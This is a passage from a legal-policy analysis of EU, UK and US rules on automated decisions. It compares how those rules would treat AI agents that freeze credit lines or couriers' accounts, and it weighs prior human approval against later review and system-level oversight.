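The Commission's text adopts the looser reading. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces it alongside the member states' changes. Under the Commission's wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing exceptions applies, and the contract exception holds "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Under recital 38, which explains the change, a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. The recital does not compare automated solutions with a decision made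 by an employee.

The Commission also dropped the phrase "right not to be subject to" such decisions. Logically, this changes very little, because a ban with exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to those exceptions. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more generously. A company could also argue that a person no longer has an individual right to enforce, but this would probably fail because the Commission kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

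### How the Council changed course

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the final text with the European Parliament. The country holding the Council's rotating Presidency drafts the compromises, and these drafts alternated between different approaches to Article 22.

| Text | Change to Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Commission, 19 November 2025 | Automated decisions "may" be taken in three cases, and a human alternative no longer counts against the contract exception |
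| Presidency, 20 February 2026 | None, because the Presidency deleted the amendment |
| Presidency, April 2026 | Keeps "the prohibition with limited exemptions", with a recital on what "necessary" means |
| Presidency, May 2026 | Restores the "right not to be subject" to such decisions and keeps the recital |

The EU's data protection authorities gave their joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026, ten days before the first compromise. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that the authorities resisted a narrower definition of personal data, which the member states also rejected. The Presidency took the opinion into account in its April text but attributed its solution for Article 22 to requests from national delegations.

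EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed the February deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and urged governments to reject any reopening of Article 22. Two months later, the Presidency reopened it. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the rule. For the contract exception, however, a company would not have to show that the decision was possible "only by solely automated processing". The compromise would therefore keep the form of the old rule but have most of the practical effect of the Commission's change.

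The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May contains the same recital. Current law requires the *decision* to be necessary for the contract, whereas the May draft requires "such processing" to be necessary. Taken alone, that phrase suggests the stricter reading, on which the automation has to be necessary. The recital supports the opposite reading, since it allows the controller to automate a decision that a human could have taken. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it, so the article's unclear wording could leave the existing dispute unresolved.

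### The October position and the Parliament

Ministers expected to settle the Council's position at the end of June, but a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech IT association. On 7 October ambassadors failed to agree, but they succeeded on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. Germany's main complaint was weak protection of trade secrets.

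The October mandate probably treats Article 22 as the May draft did. White's summary of the mandate's GDPR changes covers personal data, sensitive data and AI training but not automated decisions, perhaps because Article 22 was no longer in dispute. That is weak evidence, though, and other parts of the text changed a lot in those months. In April the Presidency had removed a special article on using personal data for AI, arguing that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies, but a version of that article was back by October. The Council's exact position on Article 22 can be checked in the 179-page mandate, document 14756/26.

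The Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations can't start without one. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their joint draft report appeared on 25 June and largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to the summary in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

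The draft report may still change. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments to it. The privacy group noyb classed 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, so companies in the EU will be working under the current Article 22 for some time.

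### The arguments about Article 22

EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* criticises the Commission for turning "a prohibition with limited exceptions" into "a permission with conditions". It also objects to the new test for contracts. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also opposes moving away from a general ban.

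EDRi's objection about permissions is weaker than its objection about contracts, because the same three exceptions apply under either wording. The Council's compromise only partly addresses the objection about contracts. If the fact that a human could make the decision no longer counts against a company, most decisions about whether to enter into a contract could be automated without consent. People would then depend mainly on human intervention afterwards, which helps only those who ask for it.

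Business groups have said little about Article 22. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* complains in general terms of overlapping and contradictory rules that create unnecessary costs. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* accuses the Council of retreating from simplification. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) asked governments in June to take the time to get the legislation right and not to put speed before competitiveness.

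A better case for the change comes from how lenders behave under the present rule. A lender that wants to approve loans at night can't be sure that the contract exception covers automated approval, so it asks applicants to consent to it. Applicants who need the money agree, so the strict reading of "necessary" adds a consent step without leading to a human decision. On the other hand, consent is valid only if people can refuse it without losing out, so a lender that follows the law must offer a human decision to those who refuse. The Council's change would remove the reason to offer that choice. EDRi doubts that small firms would gain much from the package, and expects most of the benefit to go to companies with large data operations.

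The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz criticizes the Council on different grounds. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), he argues that governments are trimming the statute and expanding its recitals, which gives more interpretive power to regulators he already considers too strict. His criticism fits Article 22 fairly well, because the April compromise relies on a recital to explain "necessary", and the authorities that developed the strict reading would be the first to interpret it.

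### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with four new articles. In most cases, organisations there no longer have to argue that an automated decision is necessary.

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, as in the EU, and solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This is similar to the SCHUFA ruling, because an employee who merely follows a score adds little to the decision.

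Article 22B contains the remaining prohibitions. A company may not take a significant decision by software alone if the decision relies even partly on special category data, such as health information, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data behind the decision. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or is required or authorised by law, and in either case there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

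A less familiar prohibition in Article 22B could apply to agents that look for fraud. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention of crime, for which an organisation may process data without weighing its interest against the person's. Article 22B prohibits organisations from relying on these interests to make significant automated decisions. A bank whose agent closes accounts on suspicion of fraud therefore needs another legal ground, most likely ordinary legitimate interests, which does require the weighing.

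Article 22C requires safeguards for every other significant automated decision. The controller must have measures in place to:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it

The duty to inform improves on Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not itself require a company to tell people that it has made an automated decision about them. People can't contest a decision they don't know about. But Article 22C sets no deadlines, and a company can comply by acting first and offering all four measures afterwards.

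Article 22D lets the government adjust these rules by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful human involvement, which decisions are significant, and what further safeguards a controller must provide. For example, they could specify that clicking "approve" without access to the file is not meaningful involvement. They could probably also require a delay before an automated account closure takes effect. The UK could adapt the rules to AI agents fairly quickly without a new Act, though a future government could use the same powers to loosen them.

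### What the ICO adds

The most important point for agents in the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 is that human involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22C altogether must therefore involve a capable employee before the agent acts.

This lets companies choose between a prior check and later review, and the law favours neither. Later review will usually be cheaper. The ICO's draft guidance makes it harder to claim that a hurried approval is a human decision. The final version may differ in its details, but neither version can make a company choose the prior check, because the choice comes from the Act.

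The ICO has also announced a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts must take such a code into account, so it would carry more weight than ordinary guidance. The code is the natural place for the ICO to set firm expectations about agents, because its January 2026 report on them was not guidance. It would help if the code explained how to treat a series of small steps that together amount to a significant decision.

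### One credit line on two sides of a border

A hypothetical bank has customers in Dundalk, Ireland, and across the border in Newry, Northern Ireland. It uses the same agent in both places, with instructions to reduce losses on credit lines. One customer, a self-employed tiler, has a credit line of €5,000. At 18:10 on a Friday, the agent detects that he has received little money for three weeks and has made several payments to a back clinic. The agent then ends his right to draw on the credit line.

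On Saturday he can't pay for €900 of tiles, so he loses a job that would have earned him €1,600 after materials. He complains, and on Monday afternoon an employee sees that a client had simply paid late and restores the credit line. How the law treats the agent's decision depends on which rules apply. This comparison doesn't cover consumer credit law.

| | Current EU rule | Council draft, May 2026 | UK law |
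|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited without an exception | Prohibited without an exception | Allowed with safeguards |
| An employee could have decided on Monday | Counts against the bank | Does not count against the bank | Irrelevant |
| The agent relied on the clinic payments | Prohibited unless he explicitly consented or a law permits it | Same | Prohibited unless he explicitly consented or a narrow public-interest condition applies |
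| Human review | On request | On request | On request |
| Was the decision lawful? | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably, if the clinic payments played no part |

If he lives in Dundalk, the bank needs an exception under the current rule. The contract exception looks weak, because the agent could have blocked large withdrawals over the weekend and left the rest to an employee. The decision was unlawful on Friday evening unless he had explicitly consented or a law authorised it.

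Under the Council's draft, the bank no longer has to explain why an employee couldn't have decided, but it must still show that the contract made this kind of decision necessary. It could argue that a running credit line involves continual reassessment of the borrower. The temporary block still weakens the bank's case, because software could have imposed it too, and recital 38 favours the less intrusive of two equally effective automated solutions. If the agent had refused him a new loan, the bank would have a much easier case, because it can't make a loan without deciding whether to grant it.

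If he lives in Newry, the bank needs working safeguards and an ordinary legal ground for using his data, but it doesn't need an exception. The safeguards worked here, so whether the decision was lawful depends on the clinic payments. They may reveal something about his health, and if they influenced the agent even slightly, Article 22B probably prohibited the decision. The bank would have to check whether they did, either from its records or by running the case again without those payments. An agent that reads whole bank statements will come across such information all the time, so UK law may permit fewer of its decisions than the general rule suggests.

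The tiler gets his credit line back on Monday in all three columns. The main difference is who bears the loss from the weekend. If the decision was unlawful, he can claim the €1,600 from the bank as damage caused by an infringement of data protection law, provided he can prove the link. If it was lawful, he probably bears the loss himself, unless the bank broke the credit agreement or another data protection rule, such as the duty to keep data accurate. A rule that permits the decision and relies on later review therefore shifts some of the cost of mistakes from the company to the person and gives the company less reason to check first.

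### What the changes mean for agents

None of these changes was designed for agents. Recital 38 deals with contracts in general, and the UK's four articles would also apply to a credit formula from the 1990s. The Council's revived article on AI comes closest. As Cornelißen describes it, companies could rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or *operate* an AI system, which would presumably include running an agent. People could object to such processing whatever its legal basis. But a right to object is of little use against an action that takes 15 seconds, and the article doesn't replace the tests in Article 22. In *AI* (2026), noyb attacks the article for creating "massive loopholes for AI", and Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Council's approach often comes at the expense of data protection.

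The UK's reform clearly moves protection towards later review. The Council's version of Article 22 would move it less far, because companies would still need an exception before they automate a decision, although the most common exception would be easier to meet. Some of the Omnibus's other amendments would weaken later review as well, so the Omnibus as a whole is not a shift from prior checks to later review.

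The right of access is one example, because people use it to obtain an explanation. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies might then have been able to refuse a customer who wants to sue for his losses and asks why an agent closed his account. In its recital, the Commission also treated "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive, but someone who doesn't know what an agent did would find it hard to make a narrow request.

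The May draft is better for such a customer because the company would have to demonstrate an "abusive intention" and give its reasons for refusing. EDRi wants the law to state explicitly that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory. That seems a sensible addition for decisions by agents.

The package would also reduce reporting of harm that involves no decision about a person, such as a deleted database or an email sent to the wrong address. Under the October mandate, Cornelißen reports, companies would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to cause a *high* risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A company whose agent wiped its customer records and then restored them from a backup might not have to report the breach. The May draft would still require the company to document it, but regulators would learn less about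 how often agents make such mistakes.

The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. The April and May drafts would extend this duty to processors, which normally include the supplier of an agent. At present, a phone company or bank that buys an agent has to obtain safe settings through its contract with the supplier, which may be a much larger company. Under the drafts, the supplier would have its own legal duty to design for data protection, for instance by limiting what data the agent can reach or disclose. The Presidency proposed this change to make compliance easier for controllers and did not mention agents. The change may still do more to prevent a misdirected email than any version of Article 22, because it applies before the agent is switched on and does not depend on whether anyone has made a decision.

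## Which laws and proposals require a check before an agent acts?

Few laws require a person to decide before software acts against somebody. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is probably the clearest example, but it protects only people who work through platforms such as Uber or Deliveroo. California and Colorado will soon require notice before companies use certain automated decisions, but both allow human review to come afterwards. So far, the measures designed for AI agents are all non-binding: guidance, academic proposals and engineering advice.

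### Only a human may suspend a courier

Under Article 10(5) of the Directive, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or make any other decision of "equivalent detriment". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions. It also covers temporary restrictions, so a company in Uber's position could not easily defend an automated suspension by showing that it was brief.

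Suppose a delivery company in Milan uses an agent to look for fake deliveries. The agent can freeze couriers' accounts, send reports to a fraud register that other delivery companies consult, and delete files to save storage. A customer complains that her dinner never arrived. The courier's phone recorded a position 90 metres from her door, and the agent concludes that he kept the food. The agent may recommend freezing his account, but an employee has to decide.

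The words "equivalent detriment" make the rule harder to avoid. If the agent left the account open but offered the courier no more deliveries, he would lose just as much income, so a human should have made that decision too. It is less clear whether a human must also decide to refuse him payment for the disputed delivery, because Article 11 lists refusals of payment among the decisions that need written reasons, whereas Article 10(5) does not mention them.

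Article 11 also provides for later review. The company must give the courier its written reasons by the day the freeze takes effect, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks of receiving it. If the freeze infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of the original decision or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. Because the two deadlines run from different dates, a courier who asks for a review on day 10 may wait until day 24 for an answer, although the company should have corrected a wrongful freeze by day 14.

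Article 11 excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion, so the Directive guarantees these people a human decision beforehand but not a review afterwards, the reverse of what most automated-decision laws do.

Article 10(5) does not say how much thought the human must give the decision, which is an obvious weakness. An employee who clicks through 200 recommended freezes in a morning has arguably "decided" every one. The law firm DLA Piper warns that review by people with little time, information or practical authority can become "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, similarly defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions (EDPS, 2025). That standard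 is demanding because a company would need to know how often its reviewers correct the software and how often those corrections are right.

Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. A reviewer who rejects half of the agent's recommendations and slows down the queue therefore has some legal protection, which the AI Act's rules on overseers do not expressly provide. However, the Directive sets no minimum time per case, and protection from dismissal will not eliminate people's tendency to approve nearly everything an agent proposes.

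### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the Directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. A law on employment status does not necessarily stop software from suspending workers, so these partial steps may do little for a courier whose account an agent has frozen.

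Some large countries are far behind. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries that had not published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark. France's labour minister had already said that his country would be late. The Czech Republic is closer, and in August Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main provisions of its draft law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

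The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind a private company until national law implements it. If the courier worked in Berlin, he would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and the company could argue that one of the article's exceptions applied. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Once national rules exist, platforms that break Article 10(5) will face the same maximum fines as under the GDPR.

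### California's notice and opt-out

California's new regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply to significant decisions on finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare if the technology replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves an agent's proposals without reading them would not meet these conditions. Smaller businesses are exempt unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing data.

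The company must give notice by the time it collects the data it plans to use. The notice must describe the kind of output the system produces, the categories of data that affect it, the role a human plays, and how the company would decide about somebody who opts out. Writing such a notice is manageable for a credit score. For an agent told to "reduce fraud", the company would first have to work out which significant decisions the agent might take. The duty to write the notice may therefore restrain agents more than the notice itself does, because most people will receive it when they sign up and will have forgotten it by the time the agent acts.

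An opt-out is a prior check for people who use it. But a company may instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, in which case nobody has to review the decision before the agent acts. Companies that want fast agents will presumably choose the appeal. Companies need not offer either safeguard for some tools that only assess how well applicants would perform, provided the tools work and do not discriminate unlawfully.

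### What remains of Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old Act required companies to assess the impact of "high-risk" AI systems. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the impact assessments among the duties the legislature dropped.

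Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision" about housing, jobs, lending, insurance or another listed area. Unlike Article 22, it defines a decision to include an "action" about a person, which should reduce arguments over whether an agent's tool call counts as a decision. An adverse outcome triggers most of the person's rights. The definition of that term mentions only decisions, but a court would probably read the two definitions together.

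| When | What the company must do in Colorado |
|---|---|
| Before it uses the technology | Give notice, for which a prominent public notice is enough |
| Within 30 days of an adverse decision | Describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and explain the person's rights |
| On request after an adverse decision | Explain how to correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
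| For at least three years | Keep the records needed to show compliance |

Colorado's law defines the review more strictly than most. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have training and authority, and not default to the system's output. But a company with thousands of complaints could cite the words "commercially reasonable" to argue for offering less review. And since a link on a website satisfies the duty to give notice, the statute doesn't require an agent to wait before acting.

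The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but it is doubtful whether the state can enforce it then. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the old Act in April, and enforcement was still suspended on 8 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The legal news site LawFuel reports that the suspension also covers the new law. The suspension ends 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file within 28 days of the state finishing its detailed rules. If the state finished them on 31 December and xAI used all 28 days, enforcement could not begin before 11 February, even if the court ruled on the day xAI filed.

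The attorney general's draft rules keep the January date, but his office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for another twelve months. The objection is fair but incomplete, because the same uncertainty also hurts the people the law is meant to protect, who cannot tell when the state will start acting on their complaints.

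### Does waiting help fraudsters?

Colorado's statute excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", as well as controls against money laundering. The exclusion also refers to controls "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole exclusion or only part of it. If the phrase doesn't limit the fraud-prevention part, a bank's agent could freeze an account on suspicion of fraud without the bank owing the customer a notice or a review under this law.

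The exclusion responds to a serious objection to prior checks. A thief can empty an account while the agent's request waits for approval, and a warning to the customer may also warn the thief. Directive (EU) 2024/1640, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), also allows for urgent action. It requires member states to give their financial intelligence units, the authorities that examine suspicious transactions, the power to act urgently and suspend the use of an account. However, the directive gives this power to a public authority rather than exempting the bank's software.

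Urgency also justifies skipping a check only for the steps that can't wait. When the agent in the earlier example suspected the man who had sold his motorcycle, it had to hold the transfer quickly, but closing his account and reporting him to a fraud register could wait. An agent could place the hold within a second and leave the rest to an employee the next morning, and a fraudster would gain nothing from that delay. The hold still needs a short time limit, because even a temporary hold can leave a customer unable to pay his rent.

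The company has an even milder option for the courier. The agent could require his next customers to give him a code at the door, which would make any further theft difficult while letting him keep earning. If he is honest, he would notice very little change.

A stolen login is a harder case for the Platform Work Directive. If somebody takes over the courier's account at 3 a.m. and redirects his earnings, an immediate freeze would protect him, but Article 10(5) makes no exception for it. The company could probably let the agent log out the unfamiliar phone and ask for the password again, since that restricts the device more than the account. Otherwise it has to pay somebody to be on call at night, but wrongful suspensions seem common enough to justify that cost. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm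 had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts from one American state, so the share in Milan could be quite different.

### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, proposes to choose the checks by type of action. Besides irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletion, its guidance of February 2026 recommends human approval in three other kinds of case, which organisations should define at the design stage:

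- actions with a high impact, such as final decisions in healthcare or the editing of sensitive data
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

The agent can do the rest of its work without approval if the risk is low. For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, the authority suggests that organisations consider having two people check separately, which the AI Act requires only for biometric identification. It also advises them to examine whether reviewers have enough time for each decision and whether anyone is pressing them to agree. This is all advice on complying with the GDPR, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law, though an organisation that does so might have trouble justifying itself to the authority.

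Safin and Balta propose "write staging", a design measure that reduces the number of irreversible actions. The agent writes to a draft or pending record, and the change takes effect only when somebody confirms it. If the agent was wrong, that person discards the draft and the official record stays as it was. Where the existing software has no drafts, the company can build a separate holding area, though this adds some delay. Nannini and colleagues' proposed undo function for high-risk systems has a similar purpose.

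It is hard to decide in advance which actions are reversible. The Spanish authority lists sending communications among the irreversible ones. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. They class those emails as reversible because the recipient can notice a mistake and correct it. Both are right about the emails they have in mind. A department that receives the wrong invoice can forward it, but once the phone customer's former husband has read her call records, the disclosure can't be undone. Both cases use the same tool, so a company that grades approvals by tool alone will ask for approval too often for internal messages or too rarely for external ones. Grading by recipient would work better here.

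How reversible an action is also depends on time. A freeze that the Milan company lifts after ten minutes does hardly any damage, but after ten days the courier may have missed his rent. A deleted file can be restored only while a backup exists, so classifying deletion as reversible may be correct when the company installs the agent and wrong after somebody changes the backup schedule.

An approval step can be dropped over time, as happened at the same public body. At first, an expert could confirm each document before the agent sent it. As the software became more accurate, the developers removed this step and had the agent refer only uncertain cases to a human. That seems reasonable for internal post, but it would be riskier for reports to a fraud register, because nobody would see a mistake the agent was confident about until it had done harm.

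A company can also delay an action without asking an employee to approve it. The Milan agent could tell the courier at 19:41 that it will report him at noon the next day unless he replies. US employers must similarly show candidates a background report before rejecting them because of it. The delay is useful only if the courier learns of it and somebody reads his reply. None of the enacted rules in Milan, California or Colorado requires such a delay. The UK is probably the easiest place to introduce one, because ministers can add safeguards by regulation.

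### Watching the whole system

Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, thinks that checks on single actions will not keep up as agents become more autonomous. According to the university's account of her study, she argues that safeguards should then move away from human intervention in individual steps and towards "more structured, system-level, ongoing oversight". Under her proposal, the people in charge would be able to adjust the agent's processes and, if necessary, stop them. Companies that use agents would also audit the agents' outputs, report incidents and assess the effects on fundamental rights where appropriate.

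Her argument is strongest for mistakes that look reasonable one at a time. Suppose the Milan agent normally recommends 40 freezes a day. On Thursday a fault in the positioning data places 400 honest couriers about 90 metres from where they were. An employee who reviews each case sees a complaint and a suspicious location, and may well approve the freeze. Somebody watching the totals would notice a problem before lunch. The company could automate part of this monitoring with what the Spanish authority calls a circuit breaker, which detects a predefined anomaly and stops the agent. If the breaker tripped at 60 freezes, the other 340 couriers would avoid a freeze.

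But the first 60 would not be. With oversight of the system as a whole, some people suffer harm before anyone notices a pattern, and a courier whose case is a one-off error gets no help. Where an action takes away somebody's income, this oversight should therefore supplement decisions on individual cases. The Platform Work Directive already combines the two to some extent. It also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions and to change or abandon a system that infringes workers' rights, but the evaluation is required only every two years, which is a very long interval for an agent that can freeze 400 accounts in a morning.

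### Three actions by one agent

The options lead to quite different results for the Milan agent. The American rows use a hypothetical in which the same company and an independent courier are in those states.

| Measure | Status | Freeze the account | Report to the register | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Enacted, in force in few countries | A human decides | A human decides only if the harm is equivalent | No check |
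| California's regulations | Enacted, from January 2027 | Notice, then opt-out or appeal, if it counts as denying him work | Probably no check | No check |
| Colorado's statute | Enacted, enforcement suspended | Probably no check | Probably no check | No check |
| AEPD | Guidance | Approval if the impact is high | Approval | Approval if permanent |
| Write staging, Safin and Balta | Design measure | Request stays pending | Draft stays in an outbox | Files stay recoverable |
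| Beduschi's system-level oversight | Academic proposal | Monitoring, with power to stop the agent | Same | Same |

Colorado's law offers so little because it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out many couriers, and because it excludes fraud prevention.

The column on deleting files shows the largest gap. The enacted rules do not cover deletion because it is not a decision about the courier. In most cases that causes no harm, but here it does. The courier had photographed the bag on the customer's doorstep, as the company requires. On Monday evening an employee approves the freeze, and the agent marks the delivery as closed. At 02:00, in its nightly clean-up, the agent permanently deletes the photographs from all closed deliveries, including his. When he asks for a review on Tuesday, the reviewer has only the customer's complaint and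 the location data.

Each step looked harmless or at least reversible, but together they destroyed the evidence that would have cleared the courier, and a freeze the company could have lifted in minutes may now become permanent. Requiring approval for the deletion would hardly have helped, because an employee asked to approve removing 9,000 old photographs would have no reason to think of him. Monitoring the totals would not have helped either, since 9,000 is the usual number. The Spanish authority suggests automatically evaluating an agent's partial decisions at points where errors could compound, but somebody first has to identify those points.

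A limit in the deletion tool would work better here. The tool could block the deletion of any file connected with a frozen account or an open complaint, a kind of restriction Safin and Balta call "tool fencing". The company still has to foresee the connection between frozen accounts and photographs, and it will miss other connections, so it could also keep all deleted files recoverable for a month. The courier would have his photograph back on Tuesday, but the company would also keep thousands of pictures of strangers' front doors for longer than it needs them, and would have to justify that under the GDPR.
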